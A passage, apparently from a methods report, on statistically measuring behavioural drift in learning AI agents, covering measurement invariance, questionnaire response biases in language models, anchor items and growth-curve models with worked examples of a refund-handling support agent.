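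With five items and two occasions, equal loadings add four constraints, because one loading must set the trait's scale. Equal intercepts add another four, because the trait's average is free to change between the occasions. Equal error variances add five more.

The statistic χ² measures the mismatch between a model and the data. Adding four true constraints to the model raises χ² by about 4 on average, and by more than 9.5 only one time in twenty. But the increase from a false constraint grows with the number of respondents, so one that adds 2 to χ² with 100 respondents will add about 20 with 1,000. The test is therefore likely to miss important shifts in small studies and to detect trivial ones in very large studies.

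To get around this, researchers also use indices that depend less on sample size. Two common ones are

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

N is the number of respondents. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of averages, variances and covariances in the data minus the number of values the model estimates. The zeros mark a baseline model that treats all items as unrelated. By convention, a good model has a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06, though many researchers accept 0.90 and 0.08. A step up the levels passes if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01.

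These cut-offs come from simulations of particular kinds of model and may not suit another test. They also apply to the fit of all items together, so one badly shifted item in a long questionnaire may hardly affect the result. With a small sample, a pass may only mean that there was too little data to detect a shift.

### A completed test on people

Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) carried out the whole procedure in *Talk2AI*. Once a week for four weeks, 770 Italian adults debated climate change, mathematics anxiety or health misinformation with a chatbot. Before each conversation, they filled in questionnaires that included eight items on trust in language models and six on how much they enjoy thinking hard.

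The researchers first explored the trust items using 336 people's first-week answers. They dropped the item about always having the final word because it did not fit with the others, then confirmed a single factor for the remaining seven in a separate group of 365 people. Finally, they tested invariance across the four weeks with all 770 people.

| Questionnaire | Model | CFI | Change in CFI | RMSEA |
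|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in language models | Configural | 0.891 | | 0.110 |
| | Metric | 0.918 | +0.027 | 0.093 |
| | Scalar | 0.908 | −0.010 | 0.089 |
| Enjoyment of thinking | Configural | 0.945 | | 0.085 |
| | Metric | 0.955 | +0.010 | 0.075 |
| | Scalar | 0.944 | −0.011 | 0.073 |

Carrillo and colleagues accept scalar invariance for both questionnaires. Their order of steps is a good one for evaluators to follow, but the result is weaker than it sounds. A fall in CFI of 0.011 passes only because the researchers set their tolerance at 0.011 instead of the usual 0.010. The trust model also fitted poorly even before the stricter models were tested, although it had reached a CFI of 0.998 when fitted to the first week alone. The researchers attribute its high RMSEA to the complexity of the four-week model. The change in CFI measures only how much worse each stricter model fits, so a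 model that was already wrong can pass.

The CFI even rose when the researchers constrained the loadings to be equal. Extra constraints cannot improve a model's fit to the data, but the CFI can still rise because, for the same fit, it is higher when a model has fewer parameters to estimate. They also used a corrected version of the index, and the correction can differ between models.

The trust questionnaire includes the item "I spend a lot of time developing and improving my prompts". Four weeks of debating with a chatbot could well raise people's scores on this item without raising their trust. Each person answers seven items four times, giving 28 answers, and an overall index is not very sensitive to a shift in a single item.

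Even so, most psychologists report less than this. Dang and Ma (2026), in *Fitting RI-CLPM Is Not Enough*, reviewed 186 articles that used a popular model for separating a person's ups and downs from stable differences between people. Of the 597 variables that needed a test of invariance over time, the articles reported one for 214, or 35.8%. They reported scalar invariance for 16.4% and strict invariance for 3.4%. Some researchers may have run the test without reporting it. Common practice in psychology is therefore not a safe guide for evaluators who want to borrow its methods.

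### How language models answer questionnaires

An even shift across all items looks just like a change in the trait, so questionnaires need some protection against general answering habits. The usual method is to word some items in the opposite direction. A test of extraversion might include both "I am outgoing" and "I am reserved", and the scorer flips the answers to the second. If a respondent has a trait level *t* and a habit of agreeing that adds *b* to every answer, the ordinary items will average *t* + *b* and the flipped ones *t* − *b*. The average of these two values is the trait level, and half their difference is *b*.

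*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for acquiescence bias in people, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) measured this bias with a 50-item personality test, as the difference between scores on the ordinary and flipped items. Someone who strongly agreed with every item would score 4. People averaged close to zero, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. GPT-4 scored higher than 89% of the people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

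Those models are old, but the problem persists. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) computed the profiles of 56 models twice, once from the ordinary items and once from the reversed ones, and found that the two profiles differed. It concludes that response bias explains the apparent consistency of models' answers better than latent traits do. Reversed items often contain "not", which models handle unreliably, but this probably explains little of the difference. Leaving out the reversed items with negations changed the correlations between the two kinds of item by no more than 0.08.

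Balanced wording can also hide the habit. Sühr and colleagues point out that a model that gives the same answer to every item will score near the middle of the scale on a balanced test. Human averages are also near the middle, so the model looks like a typical person. It is safer to report the ordinary and reversed items separately, and to check whether the gap between them grows as an agent learns.

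Refusals can also distort scores. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4 had become less willing to answer opinion questions by June 2023. In a separate experiment with GPT-4, Sühr and colleagues counted each refusal as a neutral answer. Under that rule, if an agent learned to decline personal questions, its scores would drift towards the middle of every scale, whether or not its traits had changed. *Machine Psychometrics* warns that a prompt that measures uncertainty in one model may measure refusal policy in another.

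The order of the answer options also matters, at least for smaller models. When *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reversed the order, Qwen 2.5 7B gave consistent answers to only 19% of the items in a sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for only 28% of the items in a racism questionnaire. Changing the punctuation at the end of the question had much less effect.

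*MindShift* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about the MMPI, a long clinical inventory. The researchers wrote prompts meant to raise or lower a model's score on a particular scale. In large instruction-tuned models, strong upward prompts raised the score in 98% to 100% of cases, and downward prompts lowered it in 95% to 97%. The inventory's built-in check for inconsistent answers also identified untrustworthy profiles. This is good evidence that the scales respond to large, deliberate changes. It does not establish that the loadings and intercepts are the same in models as in people, because a score can respond to both a trait and an answering habit.

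These studies all compare models with people, or one form of a questionnaire with another. They give good reasons to expect invariance problems in a learning agent, but they don't measure how the meaning of its questionnaire answers changes as it learns.

### Why copies of one agent are not a sample

Talk2AI could estimate loadings because its 770 participants differed in how much they trusted chatbots. An evaluator can make 770 copies of a support agent, but the copies will all be equally generous, so they won't provide the variation needed to estimate loadings.

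Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times at a temperature of 1. The item about being inventive had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness among 470 people but only 0.25 across GPT-4's runs, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in people's answers to this item and about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's. The researchers had to leave out 18 items because GPT-4 answered them identically every time. They conclude that this test is not valid for a language model treated as a population.

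That may be true, but the experiment would have given a similar result with a perfectly good test. If the errors are independent, the one-factor model implies that the covariance between two items is

Cov(X*ᵢ*, X*ⱼ*) = λ*ᵢ*λ*ⱼ*Var(ξ)

A hundred runs of the same model all have the same level of open-mindedness, so Var(ξ) is zero. The covariances between items are then also zero, no matter how large the loadings are. A factor analysis will still produce loadings, but from noise. With 100 runs and the 42 remaining items, about 43 of the 861 pairs of items would have correlations above 0.2 or below −0.2 by chance.

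GPT-4 also answered all the items in one session, so a chance answer near the start may have influenced later ones and created further correlations.

Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, and they leave open what a proper population would be. A well-known leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from a few base models, so they are not independent. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) more cautiously uses repeated answers only to describe how repeatable a model is, and states that it has not established invariance between people and models.

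### Agents with different histories

One solution is to study agents that differ. A supplier could take 300 support agents from different shops, or run 300 copies through different simulated histories, and test them all twice. It could then fit the same series of models as in Talk2AI.

The first of the two tests cannot take place at release, because every copy is identical then. The supplier would have to let the agents diverge for a few weeks, test them, and test them again later. The result also depends on what the agents experienced in between. If they differ only because some had patient customers and others had angry ones, scores on all the items may rise and fall together because of that one cause. With more varied experiences, the same items might turn out to measure several things.

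An easier way to create variation is to tell each copy to play a different character. Sühr and colleagues report that earlier experiments that used this method, or set the first answer at random, also did not find invariance between people and models. A disadvantage for studying drift is that assigned characters show how a model plays a described role, not how experience has changed it.

### Anchor items

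A shop with a single agent can use item response theory instead, provided somebody has already estimated the items' properties from a varied group of agents. In the version from the previous section, the log-odds of a refund are *a*(θ − *b*), where θ is the agent's trait. If θ rises by some amount, the log-odds on every item should rise by *a* times that amount. The shop chooses as anchors some items it has reason to think the agent's experience has not affected. It estimates the change in θ from the anchors, then checks whether the log-odds on the other items changed as that estimate predicts.

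Here are invented results for the support agent, with *a* = 1 for every item and 400 answers to each kind of complaint on each date.

| Complaint | Refunds at release | Three months later | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcel | 20% | 40% | +0.98 |
| Missing parcel | 30% | 52% | +0.93 |
| Wrong size | 10% | 11% | +0.11 |
| Change of mind | 5% | 5% | 0.00 |
| Lost receipt | 15% | 14% | −0.08 |

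The average refund rate rises from 16.0% to 24.4%. But judging by the last three items, the trait has changed by about 0.01, and both parcel items have shifted by around six standard errors. The agent's behaviour has changed only for parcels.

The weakness of this method is that its result depends on the choice of anchors. If the shop had used the two parcel items as anchors, it would have found a large rise in general generosity and concluded that the agent had become stricter about sizes, changes of mind and receipts. Both accounts fit the figures, so the shop needs other information to choose between them, such as a line in the agent's notes about unreliable tracking data. It should pick the anchors before it sees the results, and use enough of them that one bad choice has little effect.

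Anchors also have to stay exactly the same from test to test, so it is even more important to test disposable copies of the agent. If the agent remembers the anchors, they are affected by its experience.

### Items that shift on their own

If the shop doesn't know in advance which items are safe, it can take each item in turn, estimate the trait from all the others, and check whether the answers to that item changed more than the estimate predicts. Psychologists developed such checks to find unfair test questions. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard term, differential item functioning, for items that unintentionally favour one group. In a study of drift, the two groups are the same agent's answers before and after learning.

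This check works with one agent, because repeating each item can make its estimate as precise as the shop's budget allows. It needs a correction for the number of items, because some of the 200 complaints will stand out by chance. A cluster of shifted items on one subject is more convincing than the same number scattered across the test. If most of the items have shifted, the check can mislead by flagging the few that stayed the same.

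Cacioli similarly points out that the same average gain between two model versions can come from a small improvement on every question or a large one on a few. Sühr and colleagues give an example from the benchmark MMLU, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If a developer trains a model on legal texts and its accuracy in law rises by ten percentage points, the model answers about 176 more questions correctly. The same improvement in chemistry would add only about 30. Neither gain would show that the model had become more intelligent in general, but the gain in law would raise the total score much more.

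The experiments in *MindShift* suggest another check, this time on the loadings. The shop could give copies of the release state and the current state the same instruction to be somewhat more generous, and see whether each item's score changes as much in the current state as in the release state. But the agent might have become worse at following instructions, as GPT-4 did with instructions to think step by step. All the scores would then change less, even if the items still measured generosity as well as before.

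### Does a comparison need full invariance?

Sühr and colleagues take the strict view that measurement invariance is a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. If it fails, either the test is flawed or the trait is not the same thing in the two groups, and either way the difference between their scores has no clear meaning. Applied to drift, this view would rule out any statement about how much an agent had changed until the test had passed a check for invariance.

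Dang and Ma treat invariance as evidence that scores are comparable, not as a requirement for comparing them. They cite Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), who dispute that every meaningful comparison requires full, partial or even approximate invariance. Dang and Ma would still let researchers interpret scores without scalar invariance, but with more caution and some other reason to think the scores comparable.

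There is a good practical argument for the looser view, because exact equality rarely holds and small departures from it may not matter. If the intercept of one item in 200 rises by 0.4, the average rises by only 0.002, but a test with a large enough sample will still reject invariance. The argument for strictness is stronger when the shifts are large or all go in one direction, as they did in the support agent's parcel items.

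How much invariance is needed also depends on the comparison. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 models to choose between pairs of defensible actions that reflect different cultural values. Across changes of role, topic, language and temperature, the models kept much the same rank order, even though their scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. A stable rank order could be enough for someone choosing between suppliers, but it is less reassuring for a study of drift, which tracks the level of one agent's score. Testing a frozen copy alongside the learning agent would help if the wording or the judge had changed, because the change would affect both agents, but not if the learning agent had come to interpret the questions differently.

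A common compromise is partial invariance, in which the researcher keeps most of the intercepts equal across occasions and lets the rest change. In the example with five ratings, freeing the two parcel items gives the correct change in the trait, which is zero. A model that kept the parcel items equal and freed the other three would reproduce the average ratings just as well, but would give a rise of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The usual reason for preferring zero is that it requires fewer items to have shifted. That is a reasonable assumption, but researchers cannot confirm it from the data. They also often decide which items to free by looking at the fit, which makes the result depend even more on their choices.

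Dang and Ma list several alternatives that avoid an all-or-nothing decision about each item. Alignment optimisation favours a solution in which a few items shift a lot and most hardly shift at all. Bayesian approximate invariance assumes that every intercept may have moved slightly but probably not far. Robust linking gives less weight to items whose results differ from those of the majority. A simple version would take the median of the changes in the trait implied by each item. These are 0.8 for the two parcel items and zero for the other three, so the median is zero, while the mean is 0.32. If a third item had shifted by the same amount, the median would be 0.8, so this approach also relies on most items having stayed the same.

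The shop can report the change in the average, on the anchors and on each item, and then check whether its decision depends on which one it uses. If it only wants to know what the agent will cost on a similar mix of complaints, the average is the right figure, whether the agent became more generous or just stopped trusting the courier. If it wants to predict how the agent will treat a new kind of complaint, such as a disputed subscription, the two parcel items are poor evidence.

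## How is the course of change estimated from many tests?

A shop that tests its support agent every week can estimate how fast the agent is changing, and which way. Suppose the weekly test consists of 200 unjustified refund claims, such as claims for parcels that the customer has signed for, and the score is the percentage that the agent refuses. For a single agent, the simplest description is a straight line:

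score = start + slope × time + error

The slope is the average change per week. Its standard error is the error of a single test divided by √Σ(*t* − *t̄*)², where *t* is the week of each test and *t̄* is the average week. If one test has an error of 3.5 points, five weekly tests give the slope a standard error of 1.1 points a week. Twenty-one tests, spread over 20 weeks, reduce it to 0.13. The calculation assumes that the score means the same thing every week, which is the measurement invariance discussed in the previous section.

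### A line for every copy

Now suppose a supplier has placed 300 copies of the agent in different shops. Fitting one line to all the scores would hide the differences between copies, and fitting 300 separate lines would give some very poor estimates. A growth-curve model estimates all the lines together:

score of copy *i* at time *t* = (β₀ + *u*₀*ᵢ*) + (β₁ + *u*₁*ᵢ*) × *t* + *eᵢₜ*

β₀ is the average start and β₁ is the average slope. Statisticians call these fixed effects, because they are the same for every copy. The random effects *u*₀*ᵢ* and *u*₁*ᵢ* are copy *i*'s own departures from the average start and slope. The model treats them as draws from a distribution, usually a normal one centred on zero, and estimates how widely they spread. A mixed-effects model is a regression that contains both kinds of effect.

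Whether to treat a factor as fixed or random depends on what the results should apply to. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, studied 1,200 conversations in which four language models played students with attention problems. They treated the models as fixed because they had picked those four deliberately. They gave each conversation a random start and a random slope because the conversations were a sample of all those that might have taken place.

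The model also estimates how starts and slopes are related. For example, *Tailored to you* (2026) studied people who used personalised chatbots over several sessions. For users' ratings of closeness, the variance was 4.77 for the starts and 0.12 for the slopes, with a covariance of −0.14. The slopes therefore had a standard deviation of √0.12 = 0.35 points per session, and their correlation with the starts was −0.19. People who began with higher ratings tended to gain slightly less.

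Exact copies of one agent have the same true score at release. If the model estimates very different starting scores for them, the copies may have changed in the first few days, too quickly for the fitted line to capture.

### An average that hides the worst copies

Suppose the refusal rate falls by 0.5 percentage points a week on average, and the slopes of individual copies have a standard deviation of 1.0 points a week. The average copy's refusal rate then falls by 10 points in 20 weeks.

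A slope of zero is half a standard deviation above the average. In a normal distribution, 31% of values lie above that point, so almost a third of the copies are refusing more claims over time. The slopes of the worst 2.5% of copies are at least 1.96 standard deviations below the average. These copies lose at least 2.46 points each week, or at least 49 points in 20 weeks.

With 300 copies and 21 tests of each, the supplier could estimate the average slope with a standard error of about 0.06 points a week. This figure does not measure the uncertainty in any one copy's slope. If the supplier left the random slopes out of the model and let only the starting points vary, the standard error would come out at about 0.015, a quarter of its proper size, because all 6,300 test results would count as evidence about a single shared slope.

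### Why a straight line fails on a percentage

A copy that starts with a refusal rate of 40% and loses 2.46 points a week would have a rate of −9% after 20 weeks, which is impossible. Straight lines work reasonably well for rates in the middle of the scale but poorly near 0% and 100%.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual solution is to draw the line on the log-odds scale:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = (β₀ + *u*₀*ᵢ*) + (β₁ + *u*₁*ᵢ*) × *t*

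Here *p* is the probability of a refusal. The log-odds can take any value, while *p* always stays between 0 and 1. The same fall of one unit has a different effect depending on where a copy starts:

| Refusal rate before | After a fall of 1 in log-odds | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 |
| 50% | 26.9% | 23.1 |
| 10% | 3.9% | 6.1 |

Two copies can therefore drift equally fast on one scale and at different speeds on the other. Someone who reports that one copy is drifting faster than another should say which scale they used.

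With the logistic form, the typical agent's rate of misbehaviour also differs from the average rate across agents. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examined 449 sessions between older adults and a voice assistant and labelled 455 of the assistant's 4,338 turns as drift, all of them in 160 sessions. The study's model estimates describe a typical session, one whose random effects are zero, and are lower than the observed shares because most of the drift occurred in a minority of sessions. In an invented example where agents' log-odds of misbehaving average −3 with a standard deviation of 2, the typical agent misbehaves 5% of the time, but the average rate across agents is 13%. A regulator counting incidents needs the average rate, though a user choosing an agent may care more about the typical one.

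### Items with their own effects

Some claims are easier to refuse than others. The Rasch model, which *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) applies to benchmarks, is the earlier item response model with *a* = 1 for every item, so the log-odds of success are the language model's overall level plus the item's easiness. The supplier can put each copy's line in place of the overall level:

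log-odds of refusing claim *j* = copy's start + copy's slope × *t* + easiness of claim *j*

This lets the supplier replace some claims each week. As long as enough claims stay in the test to link one week with the next, an easier set will not distort the model's estimate of how the agents have changed.

Items can also have their own slopes. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), a study of moral judgments by language models, compared a statistical model with one random effect per dilemma to one that also let the effect of repetition differ between dilemmas. In a study of drift, large differences between item slopes would suggest that the agents have changed how they treat particular claims, as in the earlier example of parcel complaints.

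Each added effect needs enough data to estimate it. *DEPART* (2026), which compares language models across 54 languages, leaves out the three-way combination of model, benchmark and language because one result per combination is not enough to separate that effect from noise. A supplier also needs repeated tests to find out whether one copy has changed on one claim in one week. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns that choosing the wrong random effects can change the conclusions, and gives its own first attempt as an example.

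### How the model treats copies with little data

A growth-curve model pulls each copy's estimated slope toward the average. The pull, called shrinkage, is stronger for copies with fewer or noisier tests. In a simplified version that considers only the slopes, the calculation has the same form as Jacobson and Truax's formula for an expected true score:

average slope + *w* × (copy's own slope − average slope)

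with *w* = τ²/(τ² + SE²). Here τ is the standard deviation of the true slopes and SE is the standard error of the copy's own slope. Take two copies whose own lines both fall by 3 points a week, in a group with an average slope of −0.5 and τ = 1.0:

| Weekly tests | SE of the copy's own slope | *w* | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.45 | −1.6 |
| 21 | 0.13 | 0.98 | −3.0 |

Shrinkage also gives a better picture of the whole group. If every copy had only five tests, the separate slopes would have a standard deviation of about 1.5, because they would include error as well as real differences. Someone who treated all of that spread as real would expect the worst 2.5% of copies to lose 68 points in 20 weeks, instead of 49.

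The same idea helps when a benchmark's tasks have unequal numbers of questions. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a Bayesian hierarchical model to stabilize the scores of tasks with few questions.

In safety monitoring, shrinkage can make dangerous copies look safer than they are. If 295 copies hardly change and five go badly wrong, a normal distribution describes the group poorly, and the model will pull its estimates for those five toward the harmless average until each has been tested enough. One alternative, a growth mixture model, sorts the copies into classes, each with its own average course. As Faleh and colleagues explain, each agent stays in one class throughout, so the method suits copies that differ from early on. Whichever model it uses, the supplier should also look at the raw scores of the worst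 copies.

### The same idea as a latent growth model

Psychologists often write growth curves as factor models instead. In a latent growth model, the start and the slope are latent variables, and every test score depends on both. For tests in weeks 0, 4, 8 and 12, the loadings on the start are all 1, and the loadings on the slope are 0, 4, 8 and 12. The means of these variables are the fixed effects β₀ and β₁, and the variances of these variables describe the random effects. With the same data and assumptions, the two approaches give the same answer.

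The latent form has two advantages. Each score can itself be a latent trait measured by several items, so the researcher can test invariance and estimate growth in one model. The researcher can also estimate the shape of the curve from the data by fixing the slope's loadings at 0 for the first test and 1 for the last, and leaving those in between free. Loadings of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 would mean that 70% of the change had happened by the second test. The mixed-effects form, however, is easier to use when copies take their tests on different days.

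### What to count as time

A shop can measure time in days, customers served or updates to the agent's memory, and the choice can change the result. Suppose every copy's refusal rate falls by 0.1 points for each hundred customers. The rate then falls by 0.35 points a week in a copy with 50 customers a day, and by 3.5 points in one with 500. If the supplier counts in weeks, it will find large differences between copies and may look for a fault in the busy one, even though the copies all change at the same rate per customer.

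However, when the company that supplies the underlying model changes it, the change takes effect on a particular date, regardless of how many customers an agent has served. An evaluator who suspects that both experience and supplier changes cause drift can include both the number of customers served and the date in the statistical model, provided that the copies of the agent have different workloads. If every copy serves the same number of customers each day, the two measures rise together and no statistical method can separate their effects.

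Researchers have measured time in many different ways. The voice-assistant study measured progress as a share of the session, and found that in five of six session types drift was rare at the start and most common in the later middle. In one kind of memory check-in, drift peaked at 30% when the session was 70% to 80% complete. *ContextEcho* counted an agent's steps and spaced its eight measurements evenly on a logarithmic scale up to step 1,500. Sonnet 4.5 had already drifted by 0.68 at step 1. Sonnet 4.6 had drifted by only 0.04 at step 5 but reached 0.68 by step 25, and Opus 4.1 never passed the study's threshold of 0.30. Tests every 100 steps would have missed the rise in Sonnet 4.6 and shown only that it had drifted by the second measurement.

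### Curves and sudden steps

Leins and colleagues come closest to a complete growth-curve analysis of an AI agent's own drift. Each of their conversations lasted 28 turns. After every four turns, four judge models rated how strongly the simulated student showed 18 symptoms of ADHD, giving a total score from 0 to 54. In the 200 conversations without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first of seven checkpoints to 7.6 at the last, as the models gradually dropped the role.

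The researchers compared several shapes for this decline. A line with a bend at the second checkpoint scored best on two measures of fit that penalise extra parameters. After the bend, the score fell by 2.39 points per checkpoint. That accounts for about 12 of the 20 points lost, so the other 8 must have been lost in the first interval. A single straight line would have given about 3.3 points per checkpoint throughout, which is too slow for the first interval and too fast for the rest. Even the slower later rate could not have lasted, because the score would have reached zero about three checkpoints after the final one.

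The statistical model also made it possible to compare slopes directly. Repeating the full description of the role slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%. The decline slowed by 87% when instructions named the particular symptoms the model had stopped showing, although the ratings used to write those instructions came from the same scale as the final score.

Some of the fits produced warnings that the data could not support all the random effects. The average slopes stayed stable when the researchers refitted the models in other ways, so the warnings mostly limit what we can learn about differences between conversations. All the drift happened within a single session, and nobody tested whether any of it lasted.

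A sudden step needs a different model from a straight line, even though a straight line can fit it well. When the system behind Mistral's chatbot changed in September 2026, the chatbot's average absolute score for presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* has 14 days of data before the change and 16 days from then on. A straight line fitted to two flat stretches at those levels would explain 75% of the variation. It would also put the month's fall at a full point and predict another one-point fall the following month, though the evidence suggests no further change.

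If the evaluator knows the date of an event, such as a new model version or an edit to the agent's notes, the model can include a jump on that date alongside the slope. If the evaluator searches the series for the most likely date, the test has to allow for the search, because the largest of many random jumps will often look like a real change. Faleh and colleagues describe hidden Markov models for abrupt changes at unknown times, which assume that each person is in one of a few hidden states on each occasion and can switch between them. They advise defining the states in advance because vague definitions lead to unstable estimates.

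### Two long series of chatbot answers

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, put over 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024, during the US election campaign. They wrote 573 basic questions and varied the wording of each in 21 ways. The campaign should not have affected the answers to 158 of these, such as questions about how the election works, but it could have affected the answers to the other 415. Another 32 questions had nothing to do with elections. Eight of the models had no internet access, so news could not have changed their answers.

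To compare answers of different kinds, the researchers converted each one into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. They then measured each answer's distance from the average for the same question over the whole period. The distances changed abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October, and varied irregularly from day to day even at temperature zero. An update to GPT-4o explains the October change, which appeared only in that model.

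The other two steps have no known cause. The first appeared on the same day in several Claude and GPT models, which come from different companies. The affected models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which the researchers had requested a fixed version. A shared cause, such as the software that sent the questions, seems at least as plausible as simultaneous updates by two companies.

The distance measure could also have missed some steps. If a model gives one answer for the first half of the period and another for the second half, the average lies midway between them, so both answers are the same distance from it. Comparing each day with the first week would avoid this problem.

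Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026), in *Changing Tunes*, asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 political questions every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed generally neutral but moved slightly to the right, and the models hedged more over time. These shifts often coincided with new versions, so a line fitted across all 36 weeks would describe a company's series of models better than the change in any one of them. *The Moving Target* tested three generations of each of four open model families on measures of trustworthiness, and also found differences between neighbouring generations, well above those expected from chance.

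These series are good evidence that AI services change, sometimes abruptly and without notice, but they contain no evidence that the services learn from use. Such series are hard to reconstruct afterwards because researchers usually cannot recover what a chatbot would have answered last month (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A shop that has saved its agent's earlier states can test them later, but only while the supplier still offers the same underlying model.

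### Seven rounds of learning in the weights

A system can learn repeatedly without moving steadily away from its starting point. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, trained a language model on seven tasks in sequence and compared three places to store what it learned. The first was a memory table in which the model looks up short sequences of tokens. The second was an adapter, a small set of added weights, that carried over from task to task. The third was a new adapter for each task, merged into the model before the next task began.

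After each task, Wu measured how far the model's internal response to a fixed set of mathematics inputs had moved from the original. The change reached 25% after the first task with the memory table and stayed near that level through all seven tasks. It kept growing with the adapters, reaching 64% for the merged version and 97% for the shared one.

The difference depends on how the successive changes combine. Seven changes of equal size in the same direction add up to seven times one change. If their directions are unrelated, the total is about √7 ≈ 2.6 times one change, and if they partly oppose each other, it is smaller. The squared total was 15% of the sum of the squared changes with the memory table and 40% to 56% with the adapters. If the memory table's seven changes had been equally large, the model would have ended √(7 × 0.15) ≈ 1.0 times one change from its start, about as far as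 after the first task.

Extending a straight line from the start through the first test would have greatly overestimated the memory version's later change. However, Wu mainly measured internal responses, and the memory version's behaviour on general tasks hardly changed. It forgot as much of the tasks it had learned along the way as the shared adapter did, so the flat course applies to general mathematics and code, not to everything the model knew.

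### Errors that carry over from week to week

The simple growth-curve model assumes that each test's error is independent of the one before, but real series often violate this assumption. Claude Opus 5 gave unusually neutral answers on five days in one week, and the same disturbance would probably have affected any test that week. Cen and colleagues note that the daily answers they collected were highly correlated and sometimes identical. They calculated their error bars for sensitivity to wording within each day, because treating the days as independent would have made the bars too small.

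A common remedy is to model each error as a fraction ρ of the previous one plus new noise. In a long series with ρ = 0.5, the true standard error of the slope is about √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) = 1.7 times the one calculated from the simple model. A slope that appears to be 2.6 standard errors from zero is then only 1.5 standard errors away.

In an agent with a memory, each random change, such as a new note, may last until another one reverses it. Scores that accumulate such changes follow a random walk. They can move far in one direction without any underlying trend, and a straight line will often fit them well.

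One agent's series may not be enough to distinguish a random walk from a steady course, but comparing many copies of the agent can help. The standard deviation between copies grows in proportion to time if they have different constant slopes, and with the square root of time if they follow random walks. If it is 20 points in week 20, it would have been 5 points in week 5 with constant slopes, or 10 points with random walks. The two patterns also lead to different forecasts, because a copy that has lost 20 points will probably lose more if its slope is constant, but not if it is following a random walk.

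This comparison requires copies with separate histories. Copies that talk to each other or share a memory may all change together, and 48 agents in one network may provide little more information than one. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026), which simulated networks of that size, therefore included a random effect for each network.

### Copies that drop out or start again

Operators are most likely to switch off the copies that behave worst. Suppose the supplier removes any copy that has lost 20 points. In the earlier example, with an average slope of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0, this would remove 31% of the copies by week 20, if we ignore measurement error. The remaining copies would have an average slope of +0.01, so anyone who studied only them would conclude that the agents do not drift.

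A growth-curve model can largely correct for this if it includes the removed copies' earlier tests and if the recorded scores explain the removals, as they do here. The correction fails if staff remove copies for reasons the scores do not capture, such as complaints about rudeness. Modelling the removals as well can then help. Faleh and colleagues describe a study of university students in which an estimated hidden state, interpreted as the intention to leave, appeared on average six measurement occasions before the student left.

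Resets raise a similar problem. If a shop wipes its agent's notes in week 10, the refusal rate may jump back to its original level, and a single line fitted to all 20 weeks might show no change even though the agent drifted twice. The evaluator should start a new line at each reset, count time from that reset, and record which lines belong to the same copy. If operators reset agents when they misbehave, the evaluator should also record the reason for each reset.

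### Change within an agent and differences between agents

Suppose 10% of customers at one shop are angry, and its agent grants 10% of unjustified claims. At another shop, 40% are angry and the agent grants 16%. This difference doesn't show that angry customers make agents more lenient, because each agent might grant the same share of unjustified claims in weeks with many angry customers as in weeks with few. The second shop might have given its agent looser instructions and, for unrelated reasons, have angrier customers.

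To separate the two, the evaluator can split each agent's weekly share of angry customers into the agent's average and that week's difference from it. The model then estimates one effect for differences between agents and another for changes within an agent. Only the second effect describes how an agent's behaviour varies as its circumstances change, though it does not establish the cause.

Effects within an agent can be hard to detect when most of the variation consists of stable differences between agents. Dang and Ma simulated studies of people that tested whether one variable predicts later changes in another. When stable differences between people made up 70% or more of the variation, studies rarely had a good chance of detecting a small effect, even with thousands of participants. Measuring people more times helped. If agents' scores hardly vary from week to week, then failing to find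 a response to angry customers is weak evidence that there is none.

### Few models of an agent's own drift

Researchers increasingly use mixed-effects and hierarchical Bayesian models to evaluate AI, but mostly to compare systems that stay the same. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted such a model to 29,923 results from 54 language models, 13 scaffolds (the software that turns a model into an agent) and 9 benchmarks to separate the effects of model, scaffold and task. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used logistic models for yes-or-no outcomes and linear models for continuous scores, with a random effect for each prompt. *Skewed Score* (2025) estimated the behaviour of the judge and the system under test together, but demonstrated the method only on simulated data. A study of drift could use all these components in a model that also includes time.

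Some studies include time, but only over short periods. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) fitted three models of increasing complexity to agents working in groups over several rounds. The first included only differences between rounds, the second added a random start for each agent, and the third added a random slope. Comparing the first two models tests whether agents differ consistently from one another, and comparing the last two models tests whether they also change at different rates. A supplier could use the same sequence of models to test whether its copies are drifting apart.

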